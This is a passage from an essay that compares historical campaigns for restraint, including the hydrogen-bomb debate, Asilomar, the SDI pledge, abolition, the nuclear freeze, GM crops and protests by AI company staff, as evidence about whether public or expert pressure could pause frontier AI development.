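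The petitioners wrote a day after the first nuclear test, so they could no longer prevent the weapon and asked only for limits on its use. They were also few. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist had challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it on Japan even after that. The petition's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a critical mass of physicists could have done.

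### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to do so. Few people understood the technology better than the committee's members, and they had direct access to the officials who would advise the president.

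All eight members at the October meeting opposed the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but the members objected that its power to destroy cities had no limit. Six of them wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred a pledge by all nations not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance and the United States could answer any attack with atomic bombs.

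On 9 November the five commissioners voted three to two against the Super. Its supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller, then worked to reverse the result. Senator Brien McMahon asked Truman what moral line separated one Super from 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had simply gone home after their meeting. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead, and the first full test followed in November 1952.

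These experts disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier views, so their case does not clearly show that even the best-informed experts are powerless when states compete. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back. Galison and Bernstein show that Fermi favoured the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. He and Rabi had leaned towards the bomb on the Saturday of the meeting and called it "necessarily an evil thing" on the Sunday, though they can't have learned much about it overnight. This record conflicts with Premise 3, which assumes that informed people will act in a predictable direction.

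The debate was also secret, so no public movement could form around the committee's advice, although its members had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. Their defeat is therefore evidence about expert advice given in private, not about what the same experts could have done with voters' support.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later worked out what might have happened if Truman had accepted the advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have continued despite American restraint. It tested a bomb of several megatons in November 1955, but York thinks it would probably have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test of 1952, which proved that a much better design existed and may have left useful clues in the fallout. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet test still comes in November 1955 and an American one follows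 by April 1956, with a large stock of atomic bombs protecting the United States in the meantime.

York thinks a world without hydrogen bombs had much less than an even chance, so he is mainly arguing for a delay of some years at little risk. He wrote with hindsight that Truman lacked, and his dates are guesses about a secretive rival. His argument also depends on the atomic stockpile, and a country that paused AI development while its rival continued might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

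In 1954, Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, and with it his role in government, after an investigation in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria with new genes might cause new diseases (Michigan Public, 2025), and others worried about cancer. In mid-1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend some kinds of experiments until they could assess the dangers (Quartz, *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*). In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, with journalists and company scientists looking on. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments.

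In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this approach into federal guidelines, which the laboratories it funded had to follow. By most accounts scientists had also respected the voluntary pause, which makes this the most successful of the four attempts.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was also the easiest case. It covered only some experiments, and about seven months passed between Berg's appeal and the Asilomar conference. The scientists who called for it were among the field's leaders and could expect to resume their own work soon, under rules they had helped write. Anyone who defied them risked their reputation with the colleagues who reviewed their papers and grant applications. Commercial interest was still small. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, but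 investors had no genetic engineering industry to defend until companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976, had grown.

The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out questions that a lawyer or other non-scientist might have asked, such as whether anyone should alter human genes at all. One of the four non-scientists who took part later brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar for the twenty-fifth anniversary. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he reports their consensus that the original meeting had succeeded only because it was restricted to safety. A campaign to halt frontier AI raises the wider questions that the organisers avoided, including who should hold such power.

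Critics question whether the public gained as much from Asilomar as the scientists did. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which can win public acquiescence. In this view, the biologists gave up a few months of experiments and kept outsiders from making the rules.

The pause probably did not prevent a disaster. The expected dangers did not appear, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The precaution may still have been sensible, because nobody knew in 1974 that the research would prove safer than feared. Asilomar shows that scientists can coordinate a short pause before they have proof of harm, but not whether they could have kept it up for a decade while companies were losing billions.

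### The physicists' pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, began recruiting university researchers in spring 1985 and received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge. Its signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised not to seek or accept SDI money, according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society.

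The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986 more than 6,500 scientists had signed. The organiser John Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later put the total at nearly 7,000, including almost 60 per cent of the combined faculties of the country's top 20 physics departments. Promoters of a similar British pledge canvassed departments with 1,051 scientists, and 545 signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

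Petitions can exaggerate support because opponents of a cause seldom sign anything. A random telephone survey of 549 members of the society addressed that problem, and found that opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one (Physics Today, 1986).

So a clear majority of the relevant experts was informed and opposed, and a majority in the leading departments had publicly refused to take part. That is more than twice the 25 per cent that tipped groups in the naming game. Yet supporters and opponents alike told the Los Angeles Times that the boycott was unlikely to cripple the programme (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). Weapons laboratories and defence contractors did most of the work, and they didn't need the professors. Money was also plentiful, as the president had requested $3.7 billion for a single year (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

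Many scientists also had little to lose by signing. A physicist who studied distant galaxies could refuse missile defence money without losing a grant. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently, and that a key purpose of the pledge was to send a message to Congress and the public. Some who shared the signers' doubts disliked the method. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina expressed deep concerns about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution in putting pressure on colleagues.

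SDI continued after the pledge, though Congress repeatedly gave it less money than Reagan had asked for. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and shifted its focus to defence against shorter-range missiles. By then the government had spent roughly $30 billion without deploying a shield in space.

The scientists may deserve some of the credit for this result, since members of Congress who wanted to cut the budget could cite thousands of physicists. But the technology was extremely difficult, and the enemy it was meant to stop had disappeared. The pledge was also only one of several protests. *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, had signed a separate appeal in May 1985. Nobody can say how much of the budget Congress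 would have cut without these protests. The restraint did not last. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new missile shield with interceptors in space.

### How AI compares

| | Rivalry between states | Commercial value at the time | Who controlled the money | What people had to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | High | Hopes of nuclear power | Mostly universities and research institutes | Prompt publication and some credit |
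| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | None | Government | A weapon that a rival might build |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Small but growing | Mostly public research funders | Some experiments for several months |
| SDI | High | Defence contracts | Government | One source of research money |
| Frontier AI | High | Very large | Mostly companies and their investors | New models and possibly a lead over rivals |

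Recombinant DNA differs from frontier AI in every column, so the success of restraint there is a weak guide to AI. It also differs from the hydrogen bomb in every column, so no one can tell from these two cases which difference mattered most. Comparing cases that differ in fewer columns is more useful.

Many of the same physicists who rejected secrecy about fission research in 1939 accepted it in 1940. The danger of a bomb was, if anything, clearer by then, but the war and Breit's arrangement with the journal editors were larger changes. Rivalry with Germany made secrecy easier to accept, since withholding results served the physicists' own side. A pause in AI development would require a country to hold back its own side as well, so rivalry would probably work against it, as it worked against restraint on the hydrogen bomb.

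Respected scientists organised widespread refusals to take part in both recombinant DNA experiments and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The biologists were able to stop the experiments because they were the people doing them, while SDI could proceed without the physicists who signed the pledge against it. Whether the work can continue without the objectors seems to matter more than what share of experts object. University researchers who oppose frontier AI today are mostly in the same position as those physicists, because companies own the computers and pay the engineers.

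Frontier AI is also funded differently. The National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, but no public funder has that power over a company with billions in private investment. A government would have to use the law or restrict the supply of chips instead.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes today's arguments over AI as a repeat of Berg's moral struggles. The struggles may be similar, but Berg was only asking colleagues to wait until they had agreed on safety rules. A close equivalent would be for the heads of the leading AI companies to suspend one kind of training run for seven months while they agreed on how to test it. These four cases give some reason to hope for an agreement of that size, but none of them involved a voluntary, open-ended halt to a profitable technology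 that rival states both wanted.

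## Public movements against technologies and the slave trade

Scientists can restrain their own field by refusing to do the work, at least until others replace them. The public rarely has that option, so a public movement has to get governments or customers to stop the people doing the work. People who want to restrain AI can point to three movements that tried this: the British campaign against the slave trade, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, and the European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops. *Effective AI Outreach* concludes from such history that public concern drives government action rather than the reverse. That conclusion should be tested in the same way as the scientists' attempts, including by asking what would have happened without the campaign.

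### The slave trade, 1783–1792

The first British campaign against the slave trade tried to persuade influential people and achieved almost nothing. In 1783 Quakers, members of a small Protestant denomination, presented the House of Commons with its first petition against the trade. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) describes a friendly response but no action. One member of the House of Lords said the aim did the Quakers credit but was impossible, because nearly every nation in Europe had come to need the trade. For the next three years a committee of six Quakers canvassed members of Parliament and sent literature to clergy, bankers, magistrates and headmasters. Many praised the Quakers' compassion but told them it was the wrong time.

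Ignorance was not the main obstacle to ending the slave trade. Granville Sharp, who had fought court cases for enslaved people in England, reported in 1779 that most of the Lords he had spoken to privately abhorred the trade. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that holding a view is far from acting on it. In his experience, people more often find ways to justify what troubles them than act against it, because they don't know what to do about it. If he is right, premise 3 is harder to meet than premise 2.

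In 1787 the Quakers and a few Anglican allies founded a new committee in London and took the case to the public. Most Britons regarded Quakers as outsiders, so the committee chose Anglicans as its public representatives, with Sharp as chairman. Thomas Clarkson had researched the trade for an essay that won a Latin prize at Cambridge, and he could not stop thinking about it afterwards. He toured the country to set up local committees. The Plymouth committee used evidence given to Parliament to produce a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, which campaigners reprinted widely.

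Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. Oldfield (1998), in *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery*, puts the number of signatures at 400,000. Britain had roughly ten million inhabitants, so about 4 per cent signed. This is more than Chenoweth's 3.5 per cent, but signing a petition is much easier than joining a mass protest. In Manchester, more than a fifth of the population signed a single petition, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 people also gave up West Indian sugar, which enslaved people grew.

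That year the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords postponed the question. The trade continued for another 15 years.

### Why the trade lasted until 1807

UK Parliament's *Drive for abolition slowed by external events* attributes the delay in abolition to the French Revolution and the slave uprising in St Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Britain lost more than 40,000 lives trying to seize the colony. Mass petitions also began to look dangerous to a nervous government, which could see the start of a revolution at home when 8,000 people signed one in 1793 in Sheffield, a manufacturing town with a growing workers' movement. Discovering Bristol notes that popular support sometimes harmed the cause by frightening those in power.

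By 1805 abolition bills had failed eleven times in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The London committee sent Clarkson out to gather new petitions, but its allies in Parliament also tried a less public approach. In 1806 the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, showed little interest in it. The bill passed its early stages before the trade's defenders understood how much business it would end, and it became law that May. It succeeded partly because few people noticed it, which makes it an awkward precedent for the critical-mass argument.

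The prime minister, Lord Grenville, then introduced full abolition himself. The Lords agreed by 100 votes to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16. Public opinion can hardly have changed so much in the two years since the defeat of 1805, but the government and the war had both changed. William Pitt had died in 1806, and Grenville was more sympathetic to abolition. The historian Petley argues that the Haitian Revolution, the British victory at Trafalgar and the abolitionists' revised arguments had weakened the claim that British sea power needed the trade.

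The petitions made abolition a national question and kept it one, so Grenville had a cause to adopt. But signatures alone were not enough to pass it, since the campaign already had plenty in 1792 and abolition did not become law that year.

### Slavery itself, 1823–1838

Abolitionists had expected slavery to fade once planters could no longer import people. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, estimates that 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban on the trade took effect. Anthis and Anthis recommend that modern movements follow the abolitionists in targeting the trade first, because the public accepted this more easily than an attack on the whole industry. Ending the trade was probably the only winnable demand in 1807, but it left those 700,000 people enslaved, and campaigners did not organise against slavery itself until 1823.

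The abolitionists won ten years later, after three events. In the winter of 1831–32, about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. The colonial authorities suppressed the revolt so brutally that some members of the Commons called for immediate emancipation to prevent further bloodshed. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished most of the tiny constituencies in which planters had placed their allies. In the election that followed, candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won more than 200 of the 658 seats in the Commons. Their pledge resembles the statements that ControlAI collects from British parliamentarians, except that these candidates made it to voters before an election and could expect trouble from them if they broke it.

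In May 1833 campaigners presented an anti-slavery petition with the names of 179,000 women, according to The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England*. Parliament passed an abolition act in August, but slave owners were still powerful enough to secure £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 per cent of the government's spending that year. The act paid the people they had enslaved nothing, and it forced adults to go on working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

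### MacAskill's argument and the replies

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, uses abolition as a central example in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks why a successful campaign arose in Britain and in no earlier slave society. He calls the activism of "a fairly small group of Quakers" part of the answer, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*. Wyman-McCarthy explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that MacAskill thinks values were unusually easy to change at that moment, that history could have gone another way, and that people alive today are in a similar position.

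Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in 1944 that Britain gave up its slave system because the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* accuses MacAskill of dismissing Williams without analysis and of mentioning the resistance of enslaved people only in passing. The second charge is fairer than the first. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century, although Williams's point about free-market ideas has held up better. Walvin's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* adds that the economic explanation overlooks profound changes in British culture. Declining profits therefore can't explain why the movement began, but the £20 million paid to slave owners in compensation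 shows that economic interests still shaped what it won.

MacAskill relies on Christopher Brown's work, which raises a subtler difficulty. Brown traces the abolitionist movement to the American Revolution, when each side blamed the other for slavery and so turned a private discomfort into a political issue. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, reports that he thinks abolitionism could easily never have taken off. Advocates find this encouraging because it means people's choices mattered. But it also means that most groups who make the same choices in less favourable circumstances should expect to fail. If abolition had a one in ten chance of taking off in 1787, the Quakers' efforts would have been essential to the result, but nine out of ten equally devoted groups would have achieved little.

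Brown also doubts that the slave trade became a political issue simply because it grew past a certain size, although it was at its height when the movement began. This case does not support campaigners who expect concern about AI to follow automatically once the technology is powerful enough.

The Quakers also worked in a well-organised country. The national committee was small, but it worked through thousands of people who were used to organising. In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey studied who started the petitions in Plymouth. A petition usually began when local men signed a request for the mayor to call a public meeting, and 45 men signed at least one of the surviving requests from 1814, 1826 and 1828. Lawyers made up nearly a quarter of the signers of the largest request. Many of the signers already knew one another through the town's churches, law society,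 medical society and library. In Centola and Macy's model, demanding behaviour needs overlapping social circles like these to spread.

Huzzey warns that one town's records aren't enough to determine how much moral concern, economics and slave resistance each influenced members of Parliament. Historians also can't study the petitioners in much detail, because most of the original petitions were thrown away or burned in the Palace of Westminster fire of 1834.

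Britain's decision also did not end the trade elsewhere, and slave ships carried more than two million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. Britain emerged from the Napoleonic Wars as the world's strongest naval power, which enabled it to make other countries stop through diplomacy and the use of warships. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. A country that paused AI development first would need comparable leverage over the others, and the closest equivalent is control of the chip supply.

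### The nuclear freeze, 1980–1987

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was in effect a conditional pledge between the two states. It was easy to understand, and it spread quickly through churches and town meetings.

On 12 June 1982 up to a million people, about 0.4 per cent of Americans, marched for nuclear disarmament in New York. In August the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. In May 1983 the House passed an amended freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

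The resolution had no legal force. Later the same month the House voted to release money for a new missile, the MX, and in October the Senate rejected a freeze. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Polls had put support for a freeze at around 70 per cent, and Reagan received 59 per cent of the vote, so many people who supported a freeze must have voted for him anyway, because other issues mattered more to them.

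The freeze never happened. Advocates instead credit the movement with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles. *Effective AI Outreach* lists both this treaty and the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests among the results of mass movements. But the 1963 treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so fear of war explains it at least as well.

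Historians disagree about whether the antinuclear movement helped bring about the 1987 INF Treaty. Those who credit it point out that Reagan's language and policy softened while it was growing. In April 1982 he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and in June his government opened talks on long-range missiles. Congress also made some missile funding conditional on progress in arms control. On this view, the protests made it politically damaging for Reagan to have no arms-control policy.

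Others note that Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and that he had proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York march. Very large protests in Western Europe, where the American missiles were to go, influenced that offer more than the American freeze campaign did. Some of his advisers supported the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and for years it did. Agreement became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, by which time the freeze movement was well past its peak.

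The timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement forced the treaty. The movement was strongest when Reagan was president but Gorbachev had not yet taken power, and it got no treaty then. It may still have helped by ensuring that an American offer was in place when a Soviet leader who wanted to accept it took power. The result was also reversible, since the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

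### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996–2004

GM crops are more comparable to AI than nuclear weapons are, because private companies developed them for profit and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, the leading firm, was worth more than $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but it still lost to the movement against GM crops.

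European activists had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s, when most of the public had never heard of it, but with little success. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. American GM soya began to arrive in Europe that year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers ran far more stories about GM food, and their tone grew hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

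Even small groups of protesters against genetically modified crops got into the news by occupying Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes or undressing at the World Food Summit. Others destroyed experimental crops, often secretly, which made trials more expensive to guard. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer sell.

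Shops yielded to opposition to genetically modified (GM) food before the European Union did. Environmental groups lobbied supermarkets and handed leaflets to their customers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in 1998, and the other big British chains and several food manufacturers followed by spring 1999. Starting in 1997, some national governments also banned GM crops that the EU had approved.

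In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops until the EU had stricter rules. Under the voting weights of the time they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a proposal. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, and for years it denied having one. After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had in effect stopped approving GM crops between June 1999 and August 2003. The next approval came in May 2004. In 2018, European farmers still grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

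Opponents of GM crops in Europe had a legal advantage that AI campaigners lack. Nobody could sell a GM crop there without permission, so opponents won whenever governments failed to agree, whereas AI work continues when governments are deadlocked.

Scholars differ over what caused the shift. Some stress the activists, and others the food scares, which had destroyed trust in the officials who vouched for both beef and GM food. Some economists emphasise self-interest, since European farmers and pesticide makers had little to gain from American seeds. A fourth view is that Europeans are more cautious about new technology, but American rules were often stricter between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. The first two explanations work best together, because activists had achieved little for a decade without a food scare, and mad cow disease was unrelated to genetic engineering, so someone had to link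 the two in the public's mind.

The movement against GM crops is an uncomfortable example for people who want to inform the public, because it won by spreading distrust, some of it mistaken. Most scientists who have reviewed the evidence consider the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The case shows only that public pressure can stop a profitable product, whether or not the public is right.

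The movement against GM food succeeded in one region, Europe. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and European livestock kept eating imported GM soya. This was still a victory for people who objected to growing or eating GM food in Europe. But people who fear that a single AI system could endanger everyone would gain little from a European ban if American and Chinese companies kept training models.

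### What the movements had besides numbers

| | Allies in office | Trigger event | Buyers who could refuse | Fallback if the movement won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1807 | The prime minister | None; war and revolution first hurt the cause, then helped | Sugar buyers, with little effect on the trade | Planters kept the people they had already enslaved |
| Colonial slavery, 1833 | The government and over 200 pledged members of Parliament | The Jamaican rising | Sugar buyers, again with little effect | "Apprenticeship" and £20 million for owners |
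| Nuclear freeze | A majority of the House, but not of the Senate, and not the president | No single event | None | Both sides kept their existing weapons |
| GM crops | Ministers in several countries | Mad cow disease and Dolly | Supermarkets | Ordinary crops, at little extra cost |
| Halt to frontier AI | Individual legislators | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 | Users and business customers, few of whom have refused | Existing AI models |

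The opponents of GM crops had all four advantages and won fastest, but there are too few cases to tell which advantage mattered most. Allies in office look close to essential. The slave trade ended within a year or so of Grenville taking office, while a hostile president blocked the freeze. Several European governments in the late 1990s included Green parties that had opposed GM crops for years. No party in power in a country with a frontier developer is comparably committed to halting AI.

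Customer boycotts are harder to organise against AI than against food. A supermarket could switch to non-GM soya within months, at little cost, and advertise the change. A business that refuses the newest AI models may fall behind competitors that use them. Many people also use AI for free or as part of other products, so they have no purchase to withhold. A boycott could still push a company to adopt a particular safety measure, because that would cost the company much less than giving up its next model.

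AI campaigners can offer a reasonable fallback. A halt to training more powerful models would leave people with the ones they already use, much as a nuclear freeze would have left both superpowers with their arsenals. The public would therefore give up less than it might seem, but keeping current models would do little for investors who have paid for future ones.

Industry spending is a less reliable basis for comparing the movements against biotechnology and AI than it appears. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and when AI protests began in 2023, the AI industry was probably spending no more than that on AI policy. The AI industry has since become a far larger political force. But in 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, helped pay for the campaign for stricter regulation, whereas no rival biotechnology company ever paid for advertisements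 by Monsanto's opponents.

### Whether there is enough time

A movement that takes 20 years to win will be too late if the technology arrives in five. The table shows the number of years from the start of an organised campaign to a decision, and the date reached by adding that number to 2023, when the pause letter appeared and PauseAI began.

| Campaign | Start | Decision | Years | Same pace from 2023 |
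|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | 1996 | De facto moratorium, 1999 | 3 | 2026 |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | No freeze; missile treaty, 1987 | 7 | 2030 |
| British colonial slavery | 1823 | Act of 1833 | 10 | 2033 |
| British slave trade | 1787 | Act of 1807 | 20 | 2043 |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting from the first European activists would make the campaign against GM crops well over ten years long instead of three, and counting from the Quaker petition of 1783 would add four years to the campaign against the slave trade. The table also leaves out every movement that never won, so a typical campaign would probably take longer than these figures suggest.

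Campaigners have most reason to worry about the date at which AI systems can do AI research themselves, because progress might then speed up beyond what legislators can follow. Many of the best-known forecasts cover something broader:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, early 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people | By about 2028 |
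| Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, early 2025 | AI can do all remote jobs | About 2031–33 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers, 2023 | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |

The first two come from *Effective AI Outreach*, which gave the Metaculus date as about 2030 in early 2025, so the Metaculus forecast has since moved later. A system that could do all remote jobs could also do AI research, so anyone who accepts one of the broader forecasts should expect automated research by the same date or earlier. Altman and Amodei run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The researchers surveyed in 2023 answered before several years of fast improvement.

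On the fastest forecast for automated research, only a campaign as quick as the one against GM crops would have been in time, and at that pace the AI campaign should have won by now. If automated research arrives in 2032, a seven-year campaign would succeed and a ten-year one would narrowly fail. On the slow forecast, even the pace of the campaign against the slave trade (1787–1807) would be enough. People who agree about the history can therefore disagree about whether a mass movement is worth building, simply because they expect automated research at different times.

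### Opinion can move faster after an incident

The usual reply is that past averages mislead, because opinion can change very quickly once people have seen something go wrong. In Greece, opposition to GM crops rose by 30 points in three years. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* gives a more recent example. Greta Thunberg began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. By the following May, millions of students had gone on strike over climate change, Extinction Rebellion had blocked central London, and the British Parliament had declared a climate emergency. In June 2019, less than a year after Thunberg's protest began, Britain made it a legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050, although this tightened a 2008 law and left most of the work to later governments.

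AI may be following the same course, since Americans' awareness of the danger rose around the time of the 2026 break-ins, in what some would call a risk awareness moment. Individuals can shift even faster, at least in what they say. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent about three minutes on a short text about AI risk and two questions, and 79 per cent then said that it had made them more concerned. A fifth of the participants were the author's friends and relatives, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked later whether the concern had lasted.

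Events can also set a cause back. British opinion turned against the slave trade within five years of the committee's founding, but the French Revolution then made reform look dangerous for more than a decade. A war between the United States and China could do the same to a campaign for an AI pause, however many people had joined it. An incident might also come too late. Waging Nonviolence itself warns that by the time AI's risks are fully visible, people may no longer be able to act on them.

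Most of the delay in these cases came between the change in opinion and the change in law. Once Grenville put his government behind abolition, his bill took 82 days from introduction to royal assent. Regulators can act even faster when they already have the power. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked access in Italy within a day. The order lasted about four weeks, and many Italians got round the block with software that disguised their location. A government that already had a law allowing it to suspend large training runs could respond to an incident at that speed, without waiting for a movement to grow.

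## AI company staff and leaders who called for restraint

An AI company can stop its own training run without waiting for a law, and its staff can press it to do so. They know more about the systems than voters or ministers do, and their managers depend on them. If enough informed people can steer a technology by acting together, the effect should be easiest to see inside these companies. Before 2026, staff had twice forced a large AI developer to change course, and only one of those changes favoured caution.

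### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google took on part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After employees learned of the contract, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and promise never to build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, about 5 per cent of the staff, and around a dozen people resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

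This was a real success for a small minority, but the concession cost Google little. According to internal emails, the contract was initially worth about $15 million, though managers hoped for much more later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion the year before. Losing the contract probably did Google less harm than a long dispute with engineers whom any rival would have hired.

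The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data company that specialises in government work, took over much of the project, and by 2025 its Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the accompanying post, which said that democracies should lead in AI. The protest therefore changed one company's conduct for less than seven years and, much like the physicists' boycott of Star Wars, had little visible effect on the technology.

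### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

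OpenAI's staff came closer to acting together than any other group of AI staff has, and conditions were unusually good for it. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so the signers could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed if the company did. Some later told reporters that they had signed under pressure from colleagues and did not want to work for Microsoft, so the near-unanimous list may have overstated private support.

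The staff and the board were not simply divided over caution. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. But the staff letter also complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A board may one day have to close a dangerous AI company, and the staff showed that they could take away its power to do so. Premise 5, that decisions will change in the intended direction, doesn't follow from staff being well informed and united.

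### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies jointly published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone.

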